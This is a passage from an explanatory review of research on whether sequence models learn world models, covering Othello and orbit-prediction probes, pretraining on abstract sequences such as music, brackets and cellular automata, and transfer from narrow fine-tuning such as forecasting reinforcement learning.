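4. Repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all, always starting from the original network.

If the network's predictions depend on position, "right" and "right, right, left" should receive the same label in every repetition, however the coin tosses land. "Right" and "right, right" should receive the same label only about half the time. One score measures how consistently the network treats sequences that end in the same state alike, and another measures how well it tells different states apart. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In Othello, the state is the whole board.

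| Network and task | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer on the line, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Transformer on the line, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (an older type of network) on the line, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| LSTM on the line, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer on Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer on Othello, pretrained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

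The pretrained networks always made legal moves on the line, and over 99 percent of their Othello moves were legal. But on this test, pretraining on Othello did not help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

### Orbits without gravity

In the study's main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the planets' positions over time, about 20 billion tokens. The model predicted orbits very accurately in solar systems it had never seen. Its R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

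Newton's laws determine each planet's next position from the state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers ran a version of the inductive bias probe whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The network did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

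They next had the network predict the force of gravity between each planet and its star. After fine-tuning on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of simulated systems. To find the law that its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

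| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't include the distance. I think the nested cosines more likely mean that the predictions followed no simple law than that the network had learned these formulas as laws. The search was limited to short formulas made from a few operations, and it returns the best one it finds even when none fits well. The researchers also applied the search to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law in all five samples. This shows that the search can work, although the simple method had a much easier task because it didn't have to infer the state from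 the orbit.

The force test also depends on the planet's mass, which the original training hardly rewarded the model for learning. The force is proportional to that mass, but mass makes almost no difference to the orbits in the training data, because a light planet and a heavy one at the same distance from a star, with the same velocity, follow practically the same path. Two planets that differ only in mass are therefore practically equivalent under the training objective, like the dismissed lawsuit and the hospital contract in the four-headlines example.

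Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true force values from every test system, which partly accounted for the masses and left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression then gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ. This formula is still wrong, although its force correctly grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance.

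Knowledge of physics from text didn't solve the problem either. In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten true values of the force. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor, although all three had presumably read Newton's law many times in training.

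### Kepler's model and Newton's

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity. Either account is enough to predict where a planet will go next, so the transformer may have learned something closer to Kepler's.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure, starting with how the transformer in the orbit study received its data. It read each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. These started out as unrelated symbols, so the transformer had to learn from the data that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. It learned this only partly. A linear readout of position from the tokens' internal representations had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a set of blurry clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate without accurate positions.

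They then trained networks on simpler data, with coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding random noise during training to keep small errors from growing. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it. With only two, it has to calculate how the planet's velocity is about to change. For a short time step Δt,

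rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²

where rₜ is the planet's position at step t and aₜ is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. The network already has the two positions, so only the acceleration remains to be worked out.

This result covers only orbits around a central body of one fixed mass, whereas the stars in the original study ranged from half to five times the mass of our sun. A star's mass can't be worked out from two positions alone, so a network limited to two positions couldn't have predicted the original orbits accurately. It also isn't very surprising that a probe can find the force, because the equation above gives the acceleration by simple arithmetic from the two positions and the predicted next one. And Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so their experiments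 don't show whether a network with the Newtonian representation would do better on new tasks. They think it would, but call this speculation.

Still, their comparison shows how an objective can favour the less general model. The networks given more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. If training rewards only accurate prediction, it should favour Kepler's model, even though Newton's applies to many more problems.

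### Rules that cover part of the world

The evidence from these studies better fits the view that sequence models learn rules that are good enough for their task but fail elsewhere than the view that they learn no rules, only a large collection of shortcuts. In the Othello and chess experiments, changing one disc or piece in the network's internal board changed which moves it predicted, in the way the rules require, which is strong evidence against the second view.

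Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. Its boards were often wrong, but even the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards. In the inductive bias probe, the transformer was also worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). It seems to have kept mainly the information it needed to predict legal moves.

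This may still be compatible with the success of the probes that read almost the entire board from Othello-GPT. Those probes learned from a large set of labelled boards and could use whichever layer gave the best results, while each copy in the inductive bias probe had only 100 examples. A network may contain the full board even if other information is easier to use in a new task. Shai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their transformer, whose last layer kept only what it needed for the next prediction.

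The term "local world model" helps to describe such cases. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the Othello-GPT researchers, defined it in 2025 as a model that represents the world correctly, and influences the network's output, in only some of the situations the network might face. They suggest that local world models may be the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also point out that a network can combine a world model with unreliable shortcuts, as later studies of Othello-GPT found.

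By this definition, the championship network has at most a local model of Othello. It handles most positions from expert games, but one unusual move can lead to a position where its model fails. The random-game network's model covers far more of the possible positions. The orbit network failed in a different way, on ordinary orbits, when it had to predict force instead of position. The definition doesn't cover this kind of failure because it concerns only the situations where a model works, and a world model can also be limited in the tasks it helps with.

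Pretraining on Othello moves can still help networks with other tasks. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to answer three new questions about Othello positions: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. The pretraining transferred to all three questions, improving accuracy for all five types of network. The transformer's gain was large on the first question, where its accuracy rose from 75 to 96 percent. Its accuracy rose from 86 to 97 percent on the second and from 97 to nearly 100 on the third. The researchers emphasise that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe generally did better on these questions, but even networks with poor scores benefited.

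However, these questions are close to the original task, because they use the same list of moves as input and their answers depend on the same board. Training Shabashev's network on orders helped it forecast prices, a task about as close to its original one.

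## Training on abstract sequences before language

Pretraining on Othello helped networks answer new questions about the same board. Language is much further from a price-only predictor's training data. But text, music, computer code and order flow are all sequences in which later items depend on earlier ones, so a network first trained on music, code or order flow might learn language faster than one that starts from random weights.

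### Music, code and paired numbers

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs on classical piano music, on Java code without its comments, and on artificial sequences of numbers. They then froze the networks' main weights and trained only the representations of individual words on Spanish text. The networks could still learn which Spanish words behave alike, but they had to rely on what they had learned from the music, code or numbers to handle the relations between words.

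The results are given as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 means that the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

| First training | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random Spanish words, at their usual frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of numbers | 171 |
| Crossing pairs of numbers | 170 |
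| Java code | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

The music had only 310 different symbols and nothing to do with Spanish, yet training on it first nearly halved the perplexity on Spanish compared with training on random words. Training on other human languages helped more. Turkish led to the highest perplexity of the twelve languages tested, but that was still lower than the perplexity after training on Java code.

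In the artificial sequences, each number appears twice. The pairs sit inside one another in the nested version, as in 5 8 8 5, and can overlap in the crossing version, as in 5 8 5 8. Both versions helped equally, which is surprising because many linguists consider nesting central to human language. The ability to look back for a number's partner seems to have been enough. However, the crossing version contained some information about Spanish, because the researchers took the distances between partners from real Spanish sentences.

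This experiment shows that music prepares a network for Spanish better than noise does. Training on noise might make the network worse at Spanish, so we can't conclude that music is better than no preparation.

### Brackets before ordinary training

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained transformers briefly on formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey exact rules. They then trained all the weights on ordinary web text.

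One of these was a language of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). After reading "([{", a network can predict that the next closing bracket will be "}", because the most recently opened bracket must close first. English has similar structures. In "The reports that the company published were wrong", the verb "were" must agree with "reports", even though another noun and verb come between them. A second language allowed brackets to cross, as in ([{])}, which resembles a word order found in Swiss German.

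The main experiments used models with 160 million weights and about 665 million tokens of text. Training first on crossing brackets led to the lowest loss on text, followed by nested brackets with many bracket types. Both did better than an equally long first stage of web text. Repeating strings, such as 123123, gave no benefit. Training first on random strings was worse than no abstract training, so the random-word baseline in the older study may have made music and code look more useful than they are.

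The final model was best when the researchers used the smallest amount of crossing brackets they tried, about 30 million tokens. A model with one billion weights that trained on crossing brackets first used 33 percent fewer tokens to reach the same loss as one trained the ordinary way.

Training on any of the four formal languages also improved the models' scores on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, but training on the extra web text did not. BLiMP checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence ("Only Bill would ever complain") than to a nearly identical incorrect one ("Even Bill would ever complain").

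Hu and colleagues proposed that a formal language helps if it has hierarchical structure and if transformers can learn its rules well enough to apply them to longer strings. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) found a counterexample in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*. They built a formal language from operations in linguistic theory, including agreement and the movement of phrases. A simplified version did better than crossing brackets, although it fails the second condition. They attribute its success largely to markers that make it easier to tell which parts of a string belong together. Researchers have shown that some abstract languages help, but they can't yet reliably predict which ones.

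### List operations and cellular automata

Abstract training can use simple operations on lists of symbols instead of imitating grammar, as in *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the network reads 3 1 2 and has to continue with the sorted list, 1 2 3. In another, it reads 1 2 2 and has to remove the duplicate. In a third, it has to merge 1 2 and 2 3 into 1 2 3.

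They compared models trained first on such lists with identical models trained only on text. A model with 124 million weights that started with 2.1 million tokens of lists needed only 55 percent as much text to match a control trained on 655 million tokens, so each token of lists replaced about 140 tokens of text. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, 82 million tokens of lists replaced 2.1 billion tokens of text, about a third of the total.

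The corresponding drop in loss is small. When both 1.3-billion-weight models were trained on the same amount of text, training on the lists lowered perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3, or loss from about 3.36 to 3.31. Late in training, a model needs a lot of extra text to improve even slightly, so a small drop in loss can equal a large saving in text.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested larger models with more text. A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all change at once according to a single rule, which depends only on each cell and its neighbours. Take a row of seven cells and the rule that a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the cells beside it is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. A single 1 then spreads like this:

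0001000 → 0010100 → 0100010 → 1010101

Someone who sees the first few rows can work out the rule and predict the next row. The study's automata were more complicated, with a grid of 12 by 12 cells and ten possible states for each cell. The rule was a small neural network with random weights, which is why the title includes "neural". Each sequence had a new rule, so the language model had to infer it from the sequence's earlier grids, much as Acero's network had to infer market settings when they varied between sessions.

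Training first on 164 million tokens from these automata lowered perplexity on text by 4 percent for a model with 1.6 billion weights and by 6 percent for one with 3 billion. The larger model was then trained on 98 billion tokens of text. It kept its advantage throughout and reached the control's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. These results are the best evidence that the benefit isn't limited to small models or short training runs.

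The automata also worked better than text as a first stage. Even starting with 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, ten times as much data, led to a perplexity 5 percent higher than starting with the automata. Lee and colleagues suggest that a new model learns mostly shallow, local patterns from text, whereas with automata it has to infer a rule from the start. The comparison applies only to the short first stage, after which all the models trained on about 9 billion tokens of text.

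Benchmark results were mixed. After training on automata, the 1.6-billion-weight model solved 37.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems within 32 attempts, compared with 36.6 percent for the control. On BigBench-Lite, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent. The difference on a programming test was not statistically significant. In the experiments with lists, the largest model's BLiMP score rose from 73.2 to 75.5 percent. On tests of everyday reasoning and elementary science, where guessing gives about 25 percent, scores rose by less than one point, to 28.3 and 38.2 percent.

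### Separating music from extra English

Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, returned to training on piano music, using very small transformers with 33,000 to about 400,000 weights. The smallest model trained repeatedly on about 3 million tokens of music, then made three passes through part of Wikipedia. Its perplexity was 373, compared with 423 for models that had not trained on music, an improvement of 11.8 percent.

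The study also reports a 17.5 percent gain, and a 5.5 percent gain that remained when the largest models had nearly stopped improving. These figures come from models trained on English poetry between the music and the Wikipedia text. No model was trained on the poetry without the music, so much of the gain may come from the extra English. Nomura concludes that music provides something no amount of further training on text could replace, but the experiment can't establish this. In fact, models trained without music on five passes through the Wikipedia text reached a perplexity of 367, slightly better than models trained on music and then three passes.

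The evidence that real music is better than artificial music is also weak. Nomura compared the piano performances with tunes from a simple program. Real music did better with 12,000 excerpts, but the artificial tunes did slightly better with 3,000 and 36,000. Each comparison used a single run. A short program may therefore produce much of the structure that helps, as it can with brackets and lists.

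| Abstract training | Language model | Gain over the same model without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million tokens of lists | 124 million weights | same loss with 55 percent of the text |
| 82 million tokens of lists | 1.3 billion weights | same loss with 66 percent of the text |
| 164 million tokens of automata | 3 billion weights | 6 percent lower perplexity |
| About 3 million tokens of piano music | 33,000 weights | 11.8 percent lower perplexity |

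### What carries over

Researchers think that training on abstract sequences teaches a network general ways of using earlier parts of a sequence. The simplest is copying. Suppose an article has already mentioned Kevin Hassett. When "Kevin" appears again, the network can find the earlier "Kevin" and predict the word that followed it, "Hassett". This method works for any symbols, so a network can learn it without words.

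In a transformer, the attention layers do this by bringing information from earlier tokens to the current position. Each attention layer contains several units called heads, and researchers call the heads that copy in this way induction heads. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained on automata had 22 times as many heads with the look-back part of this pattern as untrained networks. Networks trained on text also develop induction heads, so abstract training may mainly make them appear earlier.

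Hu and colleagues identified the attention heads that a network used to predict nested brackets. After the network had trained on text, they removed heads and measured the effect, and found that the bracket heads were still crucial to its performance on grammar tests.

Jiang and colleagues tested recall in tiny transformers. The network read 30 pairs of symbols, then saw the first symbol of one pair again and had to name its partner. Training on nested brackets first raised accuracy from 11 percent to 98 percent. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the abstract sequences. It also disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, so it didn't come only from the sizes of the weights. Recall can't fully explain the gains on text, though, because training on merging lists is among the best preparations for text but didn't help with this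 task.

The studies disagree about which layers matter most. Besides attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. When Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network after training on automata, resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most, and keeping the feed-forward layers made web text harder to learn. For natural language, Jiang and colleagues found instead that keeping only the feed-forward layers worked better than keeping only the attention layers or keeping everything. Attention mattered more for pure computer code.

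The difference may come from the abstract data. Sorting is the same operation every time, so a network can store it in its weights, while each automaton has a new rule that the network must infer from the sequence. Neither study tested this explanation.

Word meanings can't carry over, because the abstract data contain no words. All three 2026 studies of list operations, automata and music reset the part of the network that represents individual tokens before training on text. Just after this reset, Nomura's models had a perplexity of about 50,000, roughly the size of the vocabulary, so they predicted tokens no better than guessing. Facts can't carry over either, because a sorted list contains no information about what a court does or who won an election.

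### Measuring a head start in data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring the value of earlier training as a quantity of data. Their measure, effective data transferred, is the amount of extra data on the new task that a model starting from random weights would need to match the pretrained one. In the experiment with lists and a model of 1.3 billion weights, the effective data transferred was 2.1 billion tokens of text.

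They found that the effective data transferred roughly follows the formula

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of data that the pretrained model gets for the new task, and N is its number of weights. The constants k, α and β depend on the two kinds of data and come from fitting the formula to experiments. For models that went from English text to Python code, α was about 0.18 and β about 0.38.

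Suppose pretraining on text is worth 50 million characters of code to a model that has 1 million characters of code to train on. If the model had 10 million characters instead, the pretraining would be worth 50 million × 10^0.18, or about 76 million, but this would be less than 8 times the available code, down from 50 times. If the model still had 1 million characters of code but ten times as many weights, the pretraining would be worth 50 million × 10^0.38, or about 120 million.

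This is an early fit to older models, and it applies only when data for the new task are scarce. The text-to-code constants also don't seem to describe abstract training. With α at 0.18, the speed-up from training on automata should have shrunk as the models were trained on more text, but Lee and colleagues found that it grew.

### Prices as the abstract sequence

None of the experiments in this section used market data, and the studies of price-only predictors described earlier didn't test their models on text. But order flow has some of the features that seem to help. Acero turned each order into four tokens, just as Nomura turned each note into four, for its position in the bar, pitch, length and loudness. Predicting orders also requires a network to infer hidden settings from context, as predicting automata does. A network trained on orders might therefore learn language faster than an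 untrained one. A series of returns is less promising because it is close to noise, and training on random strings made language learning worse.

Too much training could be a problem. The best results with brackets and lists came from short warm-ups, sometimes of only a few million tokens, whereas TradeFM trained on 10.7 billion tokens of market data. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried five kinds of abstract training before a chemistry task. For four of them, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of training and then faded, and the largest amounts often left the network worse than one starting from random weights. The exception was cellular automata, the only task that the network never fully learned. No network can fully learn a market either, so market data might be another exception. Otherwise, a model trained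 until it was good at predicting orders could be a poor starting point for language.

Similarity to the later task isn't a reliable guide either. In the chemistry study, the most helpful abstract task was reversing a list, although bracket sequences look much more like the notation for molecules. Researchers would have to run an experiment to find out whether training on orders helps a network learn language. They could take a network trained on orders, reset its token representations and train it on text. They would need to compare it with a network that started untrained, one first trained on shuffled orders and one trained on extra text instead of orders.

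Even if orders worked as well as automata, the network would still need most of its language training. A speed-up of 1.6 times would cut the text needed to train a model with 3 billion weights from 98 billion tokens to about 60 billion, and the model would have to learn the meaning of every word from that text.

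## Narrow training that starts from a language model

A predictor built on a language model already has language abilities when its narrow training begins. That training could add new abilities, help the predictor use its existing ones better, or damage them.

Developers can fine-tune a language model on almost any recorded outcome, including people's choices in experiments. In the work closest to market prediction, they train models on questions about real events.

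### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model read each question with news headlines from before the forecast date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. Its reward was

R = −(p − y)²

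where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average of (p − y)² is called the Brier score. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The rule rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 1 costs 0.30.

Reinforcement learning of this kind samples several forecasts for the same question and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. A standard method, GRPO, also divides the rewards in each group by their spread, which can encourage overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance and the model produces forecasts of 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the forecast of 1 scores worse by 0.19, so 0.9 is better on average. Dividing by the spread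 makes the two differences equally large. Because the forecast of 1 scores better nine times out of ten, training then makes it more likely. With the standard method, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, compared with 7.9 percent without the division.

The best models trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones, and Turtel and colleagues tested them on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

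| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger reasoning model, but closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that this result suggests, but does not establish, that a well-designed reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

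The outcomes can't have taught the model much about the world. A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit, so 110,000 questions carry at most 110,000 bits (about 14 kilobytes), or one bit for every 127,000 of the model's weights. The headlines contain far more information, but this kind of training adjusts only what the model writes and doesn't teach it to predict them. Most of what the model needed to know must already have been in its weights or its prompt.

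### Open-ended questions from the news

Yes-or-no questions are a weak training signal, because a model that reasons badly will still be right about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, usually the name of a person or place. A typical question asks who will become a country's next prime minister. More than 40 percent of the selected questions at first contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse.

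OpenForecaster8B, a model with 8 billion weights, gives one answer and its estimate q of the probability that the answer is right. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². This reward alone gives the model little reason to guess. An answer with a 10 percent chance of being right, stated with that confidence, earns on average 0.01 more than no answer. A model trained with only this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 percent of samples. Adding one point for every correct answer raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.11. With this change, "Unknown" appeared in about 4 percent of samples, and accuracy improved.

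The final test had 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets not used in training. OpenForecaster8B had a better combined score for accuracy and calibration than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many weights. Several larger models still gave more correct answers.

The improvement came more from better probabilities than from better answers. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 open-ended questions, accuracy rose only from 19.3 to 22.4 percent, while the probability score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. A model that assigns no confidence to any answer would score zero, so the model did slightly worse than that before training.

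Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from learning recent facts. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, because repetition led it to memorise outcomes. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on each question five times, and the questions covered events up to April 2025. A model could learn from these questions who had recently taken office, which would help it answer questions about the following months without making it better at forecasting.

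*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids training on old news by having agents forecast events that haven't happened yet. It generates an average of 2,047 questions a day, stores the agents' forecasts and rewards them once the outcomes are known. The agents' forecasts improved over time, but forecasting is again the task they were trained on.

### What forecasting practice carries over to

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster8B on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions; GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Its calibration improved on all three, so the benefit of the training did transfer. This could be useful. For example, a system could substitute "I do not know" for any answer that the model gives less than a 10 percent chance of being correct, which would reduce false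 statements even if the model knew no more than before.

Transfer between yes-or-no and open-ended forecasting questions was less reliable. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the probability score on open-ended questions only from −0.009 to 0.004, and training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. Chandak and colleagues had to train on both kinds to do well on both. If the training had taught a general understanding of how events unfold, we'd expect training on one format to help with the other.

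Checks of logical consistency gave mixed results too. After forecasting practice, violations of the rules for "and" fell by 75 percent on one measure. One such rule is that the probability of two events both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one. But the model became worse at negation. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100 percent, and violations of this rule rose by 46 percent. On average, violations fell by 15 percent on one measure and 4 percent on another. (The paper's main text gives 44 and 19 percent, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

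According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, nobody has tested whether OpenForecaster's gains carry over to betting with real money or to tournaments against expert forecasters.

### From sports to healthcare

In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate hidden quantities from a few observations. In a typical scenario, several athletes play a few matches, and the model estimates one athlete's strength on a scale from 0 to 100. A stronger language model wrote each scenario and a small program describing how strength affects results. Running the program gave a probability for every possible answer, and the researchers trained the models to reproduce the whole distribution.

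Models trained only on sports scenarios also made smaller errors on healthcare scenarios. But the same process had generated both sets. Each scenario contained three or four observations, and the model had to give a lasting property, a temporary one and two comparisons between groups. The models may have learned a general way of weighing evidence or how this generator builds its problems.

Tests written by other researchers are better evidence. On OpenEstimate, which tests numerical estimates of real quantities, the average error of a Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 29.0 to 23.3. Calibration improved on several multiple-choice tests, but temperature scaling, a much simpler correction, improved it nearly as much. Temperature scaling divides all the model's scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence without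 changing its top-ranked answer.

| Calibration error on | Original Llama | Fine-tuned | Original with temperature scaling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.223 |
| HellaSwag | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.158 | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.094 | 0.126 | 0.080 |

Zhang and colleagues fitted temperature scaling's single parameter separately for each test, which gave that method an advantage. Still, if adjusting one parameter can remove most of the error, the original model's main fault was that it was too confident everywhere. Fine-tuning did more than lower the confidence, since combining it with temperature scaling worked best on four of the five tests. We need to compare OpenForecaster8B's calibration gains on unrelated benchmarks with those from temperature scaling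 before we can attribute them to better reasoning.

### From office work to software engineering

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report the most surprising transfer in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks, which involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research but no software engineering. A program checked the final state of the files and services against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

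| Test | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in real software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Training on the office tasks changed how the model worked, though the tasks contained nothing about the software projects in SWE-Bench Pro. The model ran formal tests in 73.3 percent of its attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. It also spent less of its time rereading information. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the training helped the model use knowledge from pretraining more reliably. In one case, both versions found existing code that did what the task required, but only the trained version used it.

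This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment can't confirm it. The experiment used one model and one training run, with no comparison group trained on something else. The original model completed too few office tasks for reinforcement learning to work, so it was first trained on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. Some of its better working habits may have come from Kimi rather than from practice at office work.

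Learning to predict an environment can also help a model act in it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes models trained to predict what a computer will show after each action, such as the output of a terminal command or the next screen of a phone app. Models that began with this training later performed better on seven benchmarks, including ones for terminal use, programming and web search. This training is closer to the original argument that prediction requires understanding, because the model has to predict the consequences of actions. However, the model started with a language model's knowledge of commands and programs, and its training data was text about computers.

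### When tasks share too little

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) studied when narrow training transfers. They used tasks whose correct answers a program could calculate and always tested models on tasks left out of training.

In one experiment, language models had to diagnose invented diseases from their symptoms. Each medical specialty had its own diseases, which the prompt described. After training on 60 specialties, a model with 0.5 billion weights improved its accuracy on 20 new specialties from 37 to 66 percent. A model with 32 billion weights improved only from 78 to 81 percent, which was within the margin of error. The smaller model had learned to apply a written description to a case, which the larger one could already do.

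Training on 21 standard algorithms, by contrast, didn't help a model carry out eight others. The algorithms included sorting, graph search and string matching, which share few steps. Schwoebel and colleagues call this a weak negative result because the model scored near the minimum before training, so the test might have missed a small effect. Training on 200 visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, where each puzzle has a new rule by design, raised the score on other puzzles only from 3 to 5 percent.

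It's hard to tell in advance which tasks share a skill, and so where training will transfer. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on solutions to a programming problem in four languages and asked them to solve the same problem in a fifth. The success rate went from 28 to 30 percent for one model and from 29 to 27 percent for another, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Five versions of the same program seem to have more in common than a spreadsheet and a software project do. The models trained only briefly on each problem, so more training might have helped. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training will transfer between two tasks because they look similar.

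### New ability or better use of an old one

A fine-tuned model may score higher because it learned something new or only because it uses knowledge from pretraining more often. In the second case, the higher score is no evidence that the narrow objective could have produced that knowledge.

A simple check is to show the original model a few examples in its prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what would happen next in text-based games. In one game, TextWorld, GPT-5 gave the exact expected text 9.2 percent of the time without examples and 44.3 percent of the time with three examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Some of the gain probably came from learning the expected wording, because a correct description in different words counted as wrong.

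Another check is to sample many answers from the original model. A model that solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts and a 99 percent chance in twenty. If training raises the success rate of a single attempt from 20 to 67 percent, the model has become more reliable at something it could already do. The evidence for a new ability would be stronger if the original model failed in hundreds of attempts and the trained model succeeded regularly. This check works for programs and proofs, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but not for yes-or-no forecasts, because a model that answers often enough will give both answers.

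Schwoebel and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 164 programming tasks and tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Its success rate on single attempts fell from 78 to 70 percent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts rose from 87 to 91 percent. The trained model may have solved a few problems that the original couldn't, but five attempts are too few to tell.

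A third check is to train a copy of the model on the same questions with wrong answers. If the copy improves just as much, the gain came from the format or from extra practice. Schwoebel and colleagues trained a model on 128 tasks that involve working out how one list of numbers becomes another. It then solved 40 percent of new tasks, compared with 6 percent for a copy trained on random answers and none for the original model, without this training. The original's score is misleading because it explained its answers in sentences and the test accepted only a bare list. The copy had learned the format from the same prompts, so the researchers attribute the difference between 40 and 6 percent to learning how to infer rules.

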